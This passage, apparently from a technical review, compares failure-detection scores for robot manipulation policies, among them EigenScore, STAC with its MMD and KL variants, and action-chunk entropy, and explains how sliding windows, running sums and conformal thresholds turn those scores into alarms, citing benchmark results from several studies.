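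Logarithms also respond to relative changes, which is a problem here. If the jitter around the two routes shrinks from 1 cm to 1 mm, the log-determinant drops by 32, far more than the difference between the healthy routes and the scatter. Yet both levels of jitter are harmless when the hand moves past a carton. An α of 1 cm² would reduce the drop to about 5. On a robot, α acts as a tolerance, much like the bin width in action-chunk entropy, and the right value again depends on the task.

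### Results on language models

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on three language models and four sets of questions. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, EigenScore reached a ROC-AUC of 80.4%, compared with 74.8% for lexical similarity, which measures how much the sampled answers overlap in wording. On TriviaQA, where most answers have only one or two words, EigenScore reached 82.7%, slightly below the 83.6% for perplexity, which requires only the token probabilities of a single answer. EigenScore's advantage seems to depend on answers being long enough to vary in wording.

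In a separate comparison on CoQA with LLaMA-7B, EigenScore reached 71.2% and semantic entropy 64.9%, but Chen and colleagues copied the semantic entropy figure from another paper. Part of EigenScore's performance comes from an extra step that cuts off extreme values in the hidden states. Without this step, the 80.4% on CoQA drops to 79.3%.

Hidden states from layers near the middle of the network worked clearly better than those from the first and last layers, and the last token's hidden state worked better than an average over all tokens. Performance improved with more samples, up to about 15, and fell sharply at temperatures above 1.

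Aiersilan's test gave much worse results. Across three newer models and four data sets, EigenScore's ROC-AUC was between 43.3% and 52.9%, about the same as guessing. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden states from a single pass through the network, reached 90.4% to 100%. The test's design explains most of this gap. The data sets supplied a right and a wrong answer to each prompt. The probes used hidden states computed from the supplied answer, but EigenScore measured how much the model's own answers to the prompt varied, so it could not tell the two supplied answers apart, as Aiersilan also explains. The result is therefore weak evidence against EigenScore in its intended use, judging answers the model itself produced.

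*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested EigenScore and 15 other detectors with the same procedure on 17 data sets, ranging from trivia to code generation and tool use. How well a detector worked depended on the task and on the language model. Access to internal states raised the best achievable performance, but detectors with that access didn't reliably do better. A good result on question answering is therefore a poor guide to how well a score will work on other tasks, and robot control is less like question answering than any of the tasks tested.

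Some newer spectral scores need only one text. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, count the directions in which the hidden states of all the text's tokens have a large spread relative to the largest spread in any direction. They found that, on two data sets, this count detected false or unsupported claims better than the other methods they tested. Ettori, Darabi and colleagues (2025), in *EigenTrack*, follow several spectral statistics over a sliding window of hidden states in both language and vision-language models.

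D-Score uses only ratios, so it needs no α and doesn't depend on units. This would be a drawback for action samples, because ten samples that scatter by a millimetre in every direction would get the same D-Score as ten that scatter by ten centimetres.

### Hidden states or actions

On a robot, the K vectors can be either the sampled actions or the policy's hidden states. Hidden states are closer to the original method, but the policy's design limits which ones can be used.

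EigenScore applies to OpenVLA almost unchanged because OpenVLA also generates tokens. The gripper token, the last of the seven in a timestep, corresponds to the last token of an answer because its hidden state depends on all the tokens before it. The hidden state from which the network predicts the first token can't show disagreement, since it is the same for all K samples.

π0 and π0.5 have two parts. A vision-language backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, turns noise into an action chunk. The noise enters only the action expert. In the backbone, the hidden states are therefore identical for every sample, and their EigenScore would always indicate complete agreement. The vectors have to come from the action expert.

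The action expert's hidden states pose a problem that language models' hidden states don't, because the expert receives the unfinished chunk as input at every denoising step. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) points out that this adds noise unrelated to what the robot sees. At the first step the input is pure noise, so the K hidden states differ even if all K chunks will end up the same. At the last step the input is almost the finished chunk, so differences between the hidden states mostly reflect differences between the actions. The last step is therefore the more sensible choice, though its hidden states may add little information beyond the actions themselves.

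Seligmann and colleagues remove the noise by using the same random starting chunk at every decision. This works because their detector compares a single hidden state with those from the training data. EigenScore can't use this method, because K samples with the same starting noise would be identical.

Evidence on which layer to use comes from detectors trained on labelled rollouts. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers. Layers from about the 20th onwards generally worked best, the good layers differed by only about 3 percentage points, and an average over all layers did as well as any single one. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes monitors that use layer 20 of OpenVLA and layers 7, 11 and 15 of π0.5. EigenScore may well be more sensitive to the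 choice of layer, because it treats all directions in a layer alike, while a trained detector can pick out the useful ones.

The constant α also needs a new value. In the Stanley Cup example, the eigenvalue of 5.24 for ten identical vectors implies a squared length of about 0.52 per vector, so α was about 0.2% of the squared length. Hidden states in another network can be much longer or shorter. For actions, the effect of α depends on the units. If positions are in metres and α stays at 0.001, a 2 cm spread in position raises the sum of the logarithms by only 0.34, while an even split between opening and closing the gripper raises it by 6.9.

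In principle, the log-determinant is better suited than the trace to coordinates with different units. If α is negligible and the samples vary in every direction, converting one coordinate from metres to centimetres adds the same constant to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But ten samples of a 56-number chunk vary in at most nine directions, and the other 47 eigenvalues equal α.

### Tests on robot policies

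Park and colleagues used EigenScore as one of the baselines for their trained detector. They computed it from ten sampled actions per decision instead of from hidden states, to keep it comparable with the other sampling scores. Their version is the log-determinant of the actions' covariance matrix across samples, not divided by K.

They ran OpenVLA and π0 on LIBERO-10, and π0.5 on VLABench, another simulation benchmark. In each of three random splits, seven of the ten tasks were "seen" and three "unseen". The alarm thresholds came from successful rollouts on seen tasks only. The table gives the balanced accuracy, averaged over the splits:

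| Policy and tasks | EigenScore | Cluster entropy | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, seen | 66.3% | 55.2% | 60.7% |
| OpenVLA, unseen | 67.1% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| π0, seen | 69.1% | 54.8% | 67.2% |
| π0, unseen | 61.3% | 73.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5, seen | 55.3% | 62.9% | 59.6% |
| π0.5, unseen | 56.6% | 52.6% | 59.1% |

EigenScore has the highest average of the three, 62.6% against 61.3% for ACE and 59.3% for cluster entropy. The lead over ACE is too small to mean much. For π0 on unseen tasks, EigenScore's standard deviation between splits was 14 percentage points, and for π0.5 it scored below ACE on both sets of tasks. EigenScore's clearest advantage is with OpenVLA, which outputs only seven numbers per decision, few enough for ten samples to vary in every direction. The comparison includes only one such policy, so the link between the small output and EigenScore's advantage could easily be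 a coincidence.

EigenScore looks worse on time-weighted accuracy, a version of balanced accuracy that gives a correct alarm less credit the later it comes. It averaged 52.9%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 50%. Park and colleagues' own detector, which learned from rollouts labelled as successes or failures, had a balanced accuracy of 71% to 89%. They left all the scores that need repeated sampling out of their physical robot tests because these were too slow.

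Other 2026 comparisons of failure detectors don't include EigenScore. Seligmann and colleagues compared their method with ACE and two other scores. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) used ACE, the variance of sampled actions and two detectors of unfamiliar hidden states as baselines. The evidence for EigenScore on robots therefore comes from one set of simulations, which did not test its central idea of comparing hidden states.

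*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does use hidden states for a related measurement. It sampled several chunks at each decision and computed the average variance of the action expert's hidden states, which is the trace of their covariance matrix divided by the number of entries in each hidden state. In 500 rollouts of π0 on long LIBERO tasks, high values were rare and came in short bursts. The samples stayed close together while the arm moved through free space or carried an object, and spread apart just before it grasped something or set it down.

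The researchers interpret these bursts as moments when the choice of action matters most, and use them to train a program that selects the best of several samples. The bursts are awkward to use in a failure monitor because the robot also has to grasp the mug in successful rollouts. A threshold low enough to catch a bad grasp could also raise alarms before good ones.

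## Comparing the samples of successive decisions

Variance, cluster entropy and EigenScore all compare samples drawn at the same decision. A plan that keeps changing from one decision to the next is also a warning sign. A robot that starts to pass the milk carton on the left, then swings right, then left again will probably hit it, even if its ten samples agree perfectly at every decision.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a failure score on this idea, called statistical temporal action consistency (STAC). Their monitor, Sentinel, combines STAC with a vision-language model that classifies the attempt as fine or failing from a video of the robot.

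### How STAC works

STAC uses the overlap between successive action chunks:

1. At one decision, the program draws K chunks.
2. The robot executes the first part of one chunk and takes a new image, from which the program draws K new chunks.
3. The program keeps only the timesteps that both sets cover, which are the end of the old chunks and the start of the new ones.
4. It computes a distance between the two sets of shortened chunks.
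5. It adds this distance to a running total for the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

In the Sentinel experiments, each chunk had 16 timesteps. The robot executed 8 of them in one task and 4 in the others, so successive chunks overlapped by 8 and 12 timesteps, respectively. The comparison leaves out the gripper's open-or-close command, as action-chunk entropy does.

STAC is based on the idea that a chunk depends on an implicit forecast of where the robot and the objects will be a few timesteps later. If the forecast was right, the new samples should resemble the old ones over the timesteps they share. Agia and colleagues expected these forecasts to be wrong in situations unlike the training data, and they expected large distances between the old and new samples to coincide with failure.

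Adding up the distances catches both a slight jitter that lasts for the whole rollout and a policy that is inconsistent more often than usual. The threshold comes from the totals of successful rollouts. The researchers removed successes with jittery movements from this set by hand, because including them would have made jitter count as normal.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Diffusion policies don't give the probabilities of their chunks, so the program has to estimate the distance from the samples. The main version of STAC uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a similarity between two chunks x and y:

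k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / β)

The similarity is 1 for identical chunks and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant β sets how quickly it falls. MMD then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

MMD = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

If both sets come from the same distribution, a new chunk is as similar to the old chunks as the old chunks are to one another, so the terms cancel.

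For the milk carton, take only the sideways position of the hand, with the good routes at −10 and +10 cm, and let β be 100 cm². Two samples on the same route have a similarity of 1, and two on opposite routes have exp(−400/100), or 0.018. If half the samples go each way, the average similarity within the set is 0.509. If all the new samples then go left, the average within the new set is 1, the average between the sets is again 0.509, and MMD is 0.509 + 1 − 2 · 0.509 = 0.49. Other cases work out as follows:

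| Old samples | New samples | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| half left, half right | half left, half right | 0 |
| half left, half right | all left | 0.49 |
| all left | all right | 1.96 |
| smeared across the carton | the same smear | 0 |
| all into the carton | all into the carton | 0 |

In the first row, MMD is zero although the variance is 100 cm² and the entropy is 1 bit. STAC therefore does not penalize an open choice between two good routes, which raises both of the other scores. The drawback, shown in the fourth row, is that a policy that is equally confused at every decision also scores zero, because STAC measures only changes in the distribution between decisions.

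Real samples rarely split exactly in half, so two sets from the same distribution differ a little by chance. If the averages include each sample's similarity with itself, the expected MMD in the first row is about 0.1 with ten samples and 0.004 with 256. Agia and colleagues found that tasks with many good options needed larger batches. They drew 256 chunks per decision in two such tasks and 32 in the others.

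They also tested two versions based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. The program estimates each density by placing a small bell curve on every sample. The forward version averages over the new samples and is high when new samples appear where there were few old ones. The reverse version averages over the old samples and is high when an old option disappears. With the same β as above, a change from two routes to one scores 0.68 in the forward version and 1.32 in the reverse version, while a switch from left to right scores 4 in both. The forward version therefore penalizes a policy least for only dropping one of its options.

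### Whole sets or single chunks

A simpler score would compare the chunk that the robot was executing with the next one. When several good plans exist, this comparison depends heavily on chance. If the policy's distribution stays evenly split between left and right, two successive chunks go to opposite sides half the time. *SEAM* (2026), a paper on executing chunks smoothly, uses the term "multimodal bifurcation" for this problem, in which independent starting noise can lead to incompatible plans even when the images at the two decisions are similar.

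Agia and colleagues tested an intermediate method, which measures the distance from the executed chunk to the closest of the new samples. In PushT, a simulated task with many good options, it did worse than scores computed from a single decision. In Close Box, another simulated task, it raised false alarms in 73% of the successful rollouts with unfamiliar boxes. The researchers explain that random sampling makes it hard to draw a chunk close to one particular earlier chunk.

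Comparing whole sets can also miss failures, however, because the robot executes only one chunk from each set. If it draws left, then right, then left from an unchanged distribution, it wobbles in front of the carton while MMD stays at zero. Usually the first movement to the left should lead the policy to keep choosing left, since the next image shows the robot already on that side. But a policy that keeps sampling both directions can produce the erratic motion that STAC is meant to detect without raising STAC's score.

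### Results on erratic failures

The Sentinel experiments used a separate diffusion policy for each of four tasks. The researchers set the threshold from 50 successful rollouts under familiar conditions for each simulated task, and from ten for the physical task. They then changed the size, shape or position of the objects to provoke failures. They kept a running total for every score they compared and set its threshold in the same way.

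In PushT, the robot pushes a flat T-shaped block onto a target, and it can approach the block from several directions. STAC was the only score with a balanced accuracy above 90% on this task. The variance of the sampled actions did poorly because it was high in both successful and failed rollouts. These results are the clearest evidence that comparing successive decisions helps when a task has many solutions.

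STAC detected fewer failures when the policy made new decisions more often. In PushT, it flagged 95% of failures when the robot executed eight timesteps of each chunk, 78% with four, and 61% with two. So little changes within two timesteps that the old and new samples look alike even in a failing rollout. Making a robot replan more often, perhaps so that it reacts faster, may therefore weaken the monitor.

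In Close Box, two robot arms on mobile bases fold in the three lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of rollouts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, often failing because a robot ran into the box or a lid. STAC classified 96% of all rollouts correctly, compared with 72% for variance. Three detectors that only checked for unfamiliar observations raised an alarm in every successful rollout with an unfamiliar box, while STAC did so in 7%.

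Two other scores came close to STAC in Close Box, with accuracies of 95% and 94%. Both add noise to sampled actions and measure how well the policy can remove it. The second uses only the current decision, so the result doesn't show that comparing decisions over time was necessary. Agia and colleagues suggest that these scores did well because Close Box has fewer good alternatives than PushT.

The physical test used a mobile robot that had to push a chair under a table. In ten successful and ten failed rollouts, STAC caught eight failures and raised one false alarm. Variance caught six, also with one false alarm. The result agrees with the simulations, but the difference is only two rollouts. The physical test also used the reverse KL version of STAC, whereas the 96% in Close Box comes from the MMD version.

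### Failures with a steady plan

A policy can also fail while its plan hardly changes. In the simulated task Cover Object, two robots had to lay a cloth over a box, and the policy tended to let go of the cloth before reaching it. A second set of Close Box rollouts also contained mainly failures of this kind, in which the robots stalled or drifted away from the task. The table compares them with the results above:

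| Test | Failures flagged by STAC | Successes left unflagged by STAC | Failures flagged by variance | Successes left unflagged by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 99% | 94% | 26% | 96% |
| Pushing the chair | 80% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Close Box, mostly lack of progress | 65% | 97% | 25% | 100% |
| Cover Object | 12% | 93% | 0% | 77% |

STAC caught 44% of the failures in the last two tests combined. Most of those it caught were in Close Box, where many failures seem to have included some erratic movement. In Cover Object, STAC missed nearly all the failures.

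Agia and colleagues added the vision-language model for these cases. Twice per rollout, it received the video so far, a task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. The combined monitor raised an alarm if either of its two detectors did. It caught 93% of the failures in the two tests, and its false-alarm rate was 7 percentage points higher. On the chair task, it caught all ten failures with one false alarm.

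The model needed the whole video, because the three models tested classified nearly every successful rollout in Close Box as a failure when given only the latest image. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to stop a collision, so the researchers used STAC to detect erratic failures.

The 93% also depends on the choice of model. The researchers used GPT-4o for Close Box and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a majority vote over three prompts, for Cover Object. With the models swapped, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 95% of the successful Cover Object rollouts, and Claude did so in about two thirds of the successful Close Box rollouts. On a new task, nobody would know in advance which model to use. But both models date from 2024, and Agia and colleagues expected newer ones to be more reliable.

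### When a policy commits to one plan

Römer and colleagues object that STAC rises when a policy settles on one of several options, even though this is harmless. While the robot is still some way from the carton, its samples may go both left and right. Once it has moved a little to the left, they should all go left. The samples from just before and just after this commitment differ greatly because they come from different images, so STAC rises although the policy is doing what it should. A figure in their paper shows high STAC uncertainty at the timesteps where the policy settles on one option. In the MMD example, the change from two routes to one has a score of 0.49, while entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.

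The running total reduces the problem because a commitment adds 0.49 only once, whereas a policy that switches sides at every decision adds 1.96 each time. Successful rollouts also contain commitments, which raise the threshold, just as varied demonstrations raise it for action-chunk entropy. The problem should therefore cause missed failures more than false alarms.

When Römer and colleagues tested STAC on Sentinel's own PushT rollouts, it left 93% of the successes unflagged but detected only 49% of the failures. Its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with more than 90% in the original experiments.

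Commitments can't explain the whole drop, because the original PushT experiments contained them too. Römer and colleagues' main change was to replace the running total with the sum over the last 15 decisions. MMD is never negative, so a running total keeps growing and can separate failures from successes by their length alone, as a count of timesteps can. PushT rollouts had at most 38 decisions and lasted 31 on average. If every failed rollout ran to the limit, the successful ones must have averaged about 18. In a direct comparison across Römer and colleagues' tasks, running totals made STAC more accurate but much slower to raise an alarm.

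Thus, some of STAC's success in PushT probably comes from the length of the rollouts. Rollout length is less able to explain its lead over variance, since the Sentinel experiments added up variance the same way. The commitment objection remains plausible but has not been tested in isolation. A direct test would mark the moments of commitment in successful rollouts and measure how much they contribute to the total. It could also include the forward KL version, since Römer and colleagues used only MMD.

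### Later tests on larger policies

The Sentinel results are from 2024 and concern small policies, each trained for one task. Agia's March 2026 dissertation presents the same experiments. Others have since applied STAC to vision-language-action models, with mixed results. STAC can't be used in its original form on OpenVLA, because OpenVLA predicts only one timestep at a time and its predictions never overlap.

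In June 2026, Seligmann and colleagues tested STAC with 32 samples per decision on physical robots, using π0.5 and a smaller VLA, X-VLA. They ran about 80 rollouts per task and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every failed rollout scores higher than every successful one. With X-VLA, STAC reached 0.98 on a task with cups, but 0.35 on a task with blocks, 0.30 on a kitchen task and 0.18 on a task with a drawer. With π0.5, the results varied less, with 0.84 for the blocks, 0.72 for the drawer and 0.61 for the cups.

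On the cups task, which the researchers chose for its varied demonstrations, STAC scored higher than action-chunk entropy with both policies, 0.98 against 0.89 with X-VLA and 0.61 against 0.41 with π0.5. If commitments were STAC's main weakness, it should have done badly on this task, and action-chunk entropy should have done better. STAC's worst results came from other tasks, so something besides commitments must limit it.

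These tests also suggest that whole sets of samples may be unnecessary. Seligmann and colleagues compute a score from single successive chunks and smooth it over many decisions. This score was between 0.83 and 1.00 on the three tasks where STAC failed with X-VLA. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a single-sample version of STAC outperformed the resampled one in the *SAFE* experiments. Smoothing may remove much of the chance variation that made single chunks unreliable in Sentinel, and single chunks reflect the switches that the robot actually carries out.

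## Turning a score into an alarm

Every score described so far gives one number per decision. To raise an alarm, a monitor has to combine these numbers over time and compare the result with a threshold. STAC did much worse on PushT with a sum over recent decisions than with a running total, which suggests that the way scores are combined can matter a lot.

### Combining scores over time

A monitor can use only the latest score, add up all the scores since the start, or add up only the most recent ones (a sliding window). For example, suppose a successful rollout and a failed one each have six decisions. In the successful one, the score jumps once, perhaps because the robot has reached a fork between two good routes. In the failed one, the score rises moderately and stays up.

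| Rollout | Scores | Highest single score | Running sum | Highest sum of three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Failure | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 14 | 9 |

Judged by single scores, the successful rollout looks worse than the failed one. The sliding-window sum and the running sum both rank them correctly. If each sum's threshold is its highest value in the successful rollout, the sliding window raises an alarm at the fourth decision of the failed rollout and the running sum at the fifth. This delay grows in longer rollouts because the running sum has to exceed the total for a complete successful rollout, however early the problem starts.

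Römer and colleagues compared these options on five tasks. With single scores, the monitors flagged most of the successful rollouts and raised alarms only slightly earlier than with a sliding window. This test used the most easily triggered of their thresholds, so single scores might do better with a stricter one. Running sums were more accurate but raised alarms much later, as they did for STAC. They did much better on tasks where failed rollouts last far longer than successful ones, so the researchers conclude that running sums detect failures mainly by their length.

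The sliding window only partly avoids this problem. Römer and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 50 decisions and kept the length that worked best across all tasks, which was 15 for STAC and 45 for action-chunk entropy. But PushT rollouts have at most 38 decisions, and chair-pushing rollouts have at most 22. On these two tasks, a window of 45 never drops a score, so it is equivalent to a running sum. Choosing the window by its results also requires failed rollouts, which FIPER is otherwise designed not to need.

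The best window depends on the consequences of a false alarm. Römer and colleagues suggest that an early warning may be worth some false alarms in surgery, but that a longer window may be better in a warehouse, where a misplaced object is rarely dangerous and a person has to check every alarm.

### Failed rollouts last longer

Suppose a useless score equals 2 at every decision, whether or not the robot is failing. Successful rollouts end after 15 decisions with a running sum of 30, and failed ones continue to the time limit of 28 decisions and reach 56. A threshold of 35 on the running sum separates them perfectly, but the monitor is only a timer that goes off at the 18th decision, after the successful rollouts have ended.

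This is why *SAFE* cuts all LIBERO rollouts of a task to the same length before comparing scores. Its rollouts in SimplerEnv and on the physical robot don't need this because they run for a fixed time, even after the robot succeeds.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured the effect on LIBERO-Spatial, another set of tasks in the same simulator. Successes took a median of 13 decisions and failures 28, and the number of decisions alone had a ROC-AUC of 100%. On the first five decisions, which every rollout reached, the study's detectors had ROC-AUCs between 44% and 63%. With only 14 failures in 500 rollouts, the margins of error all included 50%, so this doesn't prove that the detectors were useless. But a high ROC-AUC is weak evidence that a detector works unless the comparison controls for rollout length.

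Cutting rollouts short removes from the test any failure that begins after the cut. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) checks for this. In its recordings of a robot moving a bowl, successful demonstrations took about 325 timesteps and defective ones 500. A cut at timestep 324 reduced the ROC-AUC of length from 100% to 50%. In 91% of the defective recordings, the gripper had let go of the bowl before the cut, so most of the evidence was still there. *Paraphrase Consensus* uses another solution, comparing only the rollouts that are still running at a given moment. These have all lasted equally long, and the moment can be late in the task.

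An unusually long rollout is evidence of trouble, so a monitor can reasonably use its duration. But a timer can measure duration with almost no computation, so a disagreement score is worth computing only if it detects failures better than a timer does.

### A threshold from successful rollouts

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful rollouts alone. To keep the chance of a false alarm in a new successful rollout at or below δ, the procedure is:

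1. Collect M successful rollouts.
2. Record the highest score that each one reached, after any summing over time.
3. Sort these M maxima from smallest to largest.
4. Use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (M + 1) · (1 − δ), rounded up.

With 50 rollouts and a target of 5%, k is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest maximum.

If a new successful rollout comes from the same source as the other 50, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in a joint ranking. It exceeds the 49th smallest of the old maxima only if it ranks in the top two, which has a chance of 2/51, or 3.9%. With the 48th smallest as the threshold, the chance would be 3/51, or 5.9%, which is too high.

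Taking one maximum score per rollout matters for two reasons. Scores within a rollout depend on one another, so 50 rollouts of 30 decisions do not provide 1,500 independent observations. The monitor can also raise a false alarm at any of the 30 decisions in a rollout. If each decision in a successful rollout had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 79% of successful rollouts would have at least one.

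Ten rollouts are too few for a 5% false-alarm target. The formula gives 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to the 11th maximum, but ten rollouts provide only ten maxima. Even if the threshold is the largest of the ten, a new successful rollout has a 1/11 chance, about 9%, of exceeding it, so only a monitor that never raises an alarm could guarantee 5%.

| Successful rollouts | Lowest attainable target | Threshold for a 5% target |
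|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | none |
| 19 | 5.0% | the largest maximum |
| 50 | 2.0% | the 49th smallest |
| 100 | 1.0% | the 96th smallest |

Yet both Agia and colleagues and Römer and colleagues used ten rollouts for their physical robots. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile. With ten values, software typically places that percentile between the two largest, where a new success has a 9% to 18% chance of exceeding it. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over ten false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. By the rule above, ten rollouts can support only the 10% target, and the 50 rollouts they used in simulation can support all except 1%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector that tracks the objects in a scene, uses the plain percentile without the correction for small samples, so it describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

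The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of rollouts that someone might have collected. A given set may contain rollouts with unusually low scores, which makes the threshold too low. If the threshold is the 49th smallest of 50 rollout maximums, the true false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 28% of possible sets and above 10% for about 3%. Agia and colleagues mention this as a reason STAC didn't meet its target exactly.

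### Thresholds that change during a rollout

A constant threshold must be above the highest score of nearly every successful rollout. If samples normally spread out just before a grasp, as in the π0 rollouts of *DIVER*, the scores at those moments determine the threshold, which is then too high for the rest of the rollout.

*SAFE*, Park and colleagues and *FailureSpot* (2026), a study of detectors that judge each moment of a rollout, therefore use a threshold that follows the usual course of the task. The technique is called functional conformal prediction. Park and colleagues build the threshold as follows:

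1. They put 30% of the successful calibration rollouts in one group and 70% in another.
2. From the smaller group, they calculate the mean score μ(t) at each timestep t.
3. For each rollout in the larger group, they find its largest deviation D from this mean at any timestep. A scaling function s(t) can allow more room at timesteps where scores normally vary more.
4. They take the (1 − δ) quantile h of these deviations.

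In the version that Römer and colleagues give, the formulas are

D = max over t of |score(t) − μ(t)| / s(t)

threshold(t) = μ(t) + h · s(t)

Each rollout again contributes a single number, its largest deviation, so the false-alarm guarantee still covers the whole rollout.

Suppose the mean score is 2 while the arm crosses open space and 10 just before it grasps the mug. With h = 3 and no scaling, the threshold is 5 in open space and 13 just before the grasp. A score of 8 in open space therefore sets off an alarm. A constant threshold would have to be around 13 to avoid false alarms before the grasp, so it would miss that score.

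The split leaves only seven of ten rollouts for the quantile, and the lowest target they can support is 1/8, or 12.5%. The band also assumes that successful rollouts keep roughly the same pace. If the robot misses the mug and grasps it on the second attempt, the spread that usually precedes a grasp comes when the threshold is low, and the monitor raises a false alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a constant threshold because unfamiliar conditions can change how fast the robot works. The mean is also hard to estimate at late timesteps, because few successful rollouts last that long.

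Römer and colleagues also tested a simpler threshold, calculated separately for each timestep from the scores of successful rollouts at that timestep. They call it the time-varying threshold, although the band also varies over time. The calculation doesn't take one maximum per rollout, so every decision brings a new chance of a false alarm, and the conformal guarantee doesn't apply.

### What the guarantee leaves out

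The guarantee limits false alarms in successful rollouts but doesn't limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm meets any target false-alarm rate. Suppose 10 of 100 rollouts fail and the monitor raises false alarms in 5% of the successful ones, or 4.5 on average. If it catches eight of the failures, 64% of its alarms are real, compared with 31% if it catches two. The guarantee holds in both cases, and someone who has collected only successful rollouts can't tell which one applies.

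A guarantee about missed failures requires examples of failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn-then-Test, a method that looks for a threshold that keeps false alarms below one limit and timely detections above another, with 90% confidence in both. The method reports when it finds no such threshold. The paper applies it to a detector trained on a policy's internal states, in 14 runs on the simulated tasks of LIBERO-X, and compares it with the conformal threshold based on maxima.

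On familiar tasks, the conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the target. Its guarantee allows such misses because it holds on average, not in every run. On unfamiliar tasks, the threshold met the target in at most 21% of runs. When Learn-then-Test found a threshold, it met the target in every run on familiar tasks and in 40% to 86% of runs on unfamiliar ones. For most targets, however, it found no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. These were presumably the hardest runs, so the comparison somewhat favors Learn-then-Test.

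The guarantee assumes that new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts, which is why results on unfamiliar tasks are poor. *SAFE* deliberately broke this assumption by calibrating on some tasks and testing on others. If the guarantee had carried over, a share of about 1 − δ or more of the successful rollouts would have gone unflagged. For *SAFE*'s own trained detectors, the share was close to that in two of five settings, OpenVLA on LIBERO and a version of π0 in SimplerEnv. In the other three, the share was lower, so there were more false alarms than the guarantee allows. None of the other scores, including those based on repeated samples, met the target in all five settings either. These curves come from a single random split of the tasks, so the deviation in any one setting may be partly due to chance.

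A partial remedy is to make the calibration rollouts more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added rollouts with distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions to both the training data for *SAFE*'s detector and the calibration data. Even using the extra rollouts only for calibration, with the detector unchanged, improved the trade-off between caught failures and false alarms in all four settings tested. For π0-FAST on a physical robot, this variant raised the area under the curve from 0.55 to 0.66, and the full method reached 0.67. *SAFECAST* calculated this area from nine threshold settings, so it isn't comparable with the ROC-AUCs of other studies. The remedy helps to the extent that engineers correctly predict what will change. For example, rollouts with extra clutter may do little to help when a robot encounters a glass jug for the first time.

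### Requiring two warnings at once

FIPER raises an alarm only if both of its scores, action-chunk entropy and the novelty of the camera images, exceed their thresholds. It measures novelty with random network distillation, which trains a neural network on images from successful rollouts to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The two networks' outputs differ more on unfamiliar images, so the distance between them serves as the novelty score. Both networks receive the policy's encoding of the image instead of the raw pixels, which filters out details that don't affect the policy.

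The reasoning is that either warning can be harmless by itself. Samples can scatter because there are two good routes past the milk carton, and the robot may be able to pick up a jug even if it looks strange. Failure is more likely when the robot faces something strange and its samples also scatter.

Requiring both scores to warn before raising an alarm keeps the conformal guarantee. Every false alarm from the pair is also a false alarm from each score, so the pair's false alarm rate can't exceed that of either score alone. If one warning were enough, two scores with false alarm rates of 5% each could produce false alarms in up to 10% of successful runs. Sentinel (Agia et al.) raises an alarm on either warning despite this risk, because its two detectors look for different kinds of failure and requiring both to warn would miss most of the failures each is meant to catch.

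Römer and colleagues tested both rules with all three thresholds, averaged over the five tasks:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left unflagged | Average time of alarm (share of time limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both warnings (AND) | constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| both warnings (AND) | band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| both warnings (AND) | time-varying | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
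| either warning (OR) | constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| either warning (OR) | band | 98% | 18% | 0.08 |
| either warning (OR) | time-varying | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

With OR and the time-varying threshold, the monitor catches every failure, but only because it flags nearly everything. With AND and the same threshold, it catches 91% of failures and raises no alarm on 65% of successes. Action-chunk entropy without the novelty condition caught 92% of failures and raised no alarm on 56% of successes, so adding the novelty condition removes some false alarms while catching almost as many failures.

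Römer and colleagues chose AND with the time-varying threshold, which has no guarantee, for FIPER's main results. With this threshold, the monitor interrupts 35% of successful rollouts. The two thresholds with a guarantee had lower false alarm rates, 13% and 16%, but these were still above the targets, which averaged 5.5%. Römer and colleagues point out that many of the test rollouts took place under changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They also used the same successful rollouts to train the novelty score and to calibrate its threshold. A network tends to do better on images it has trained on, so the novelty scores during calibration were probably too low, which would make the threshold too low as well.

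### Rewarding early alarms

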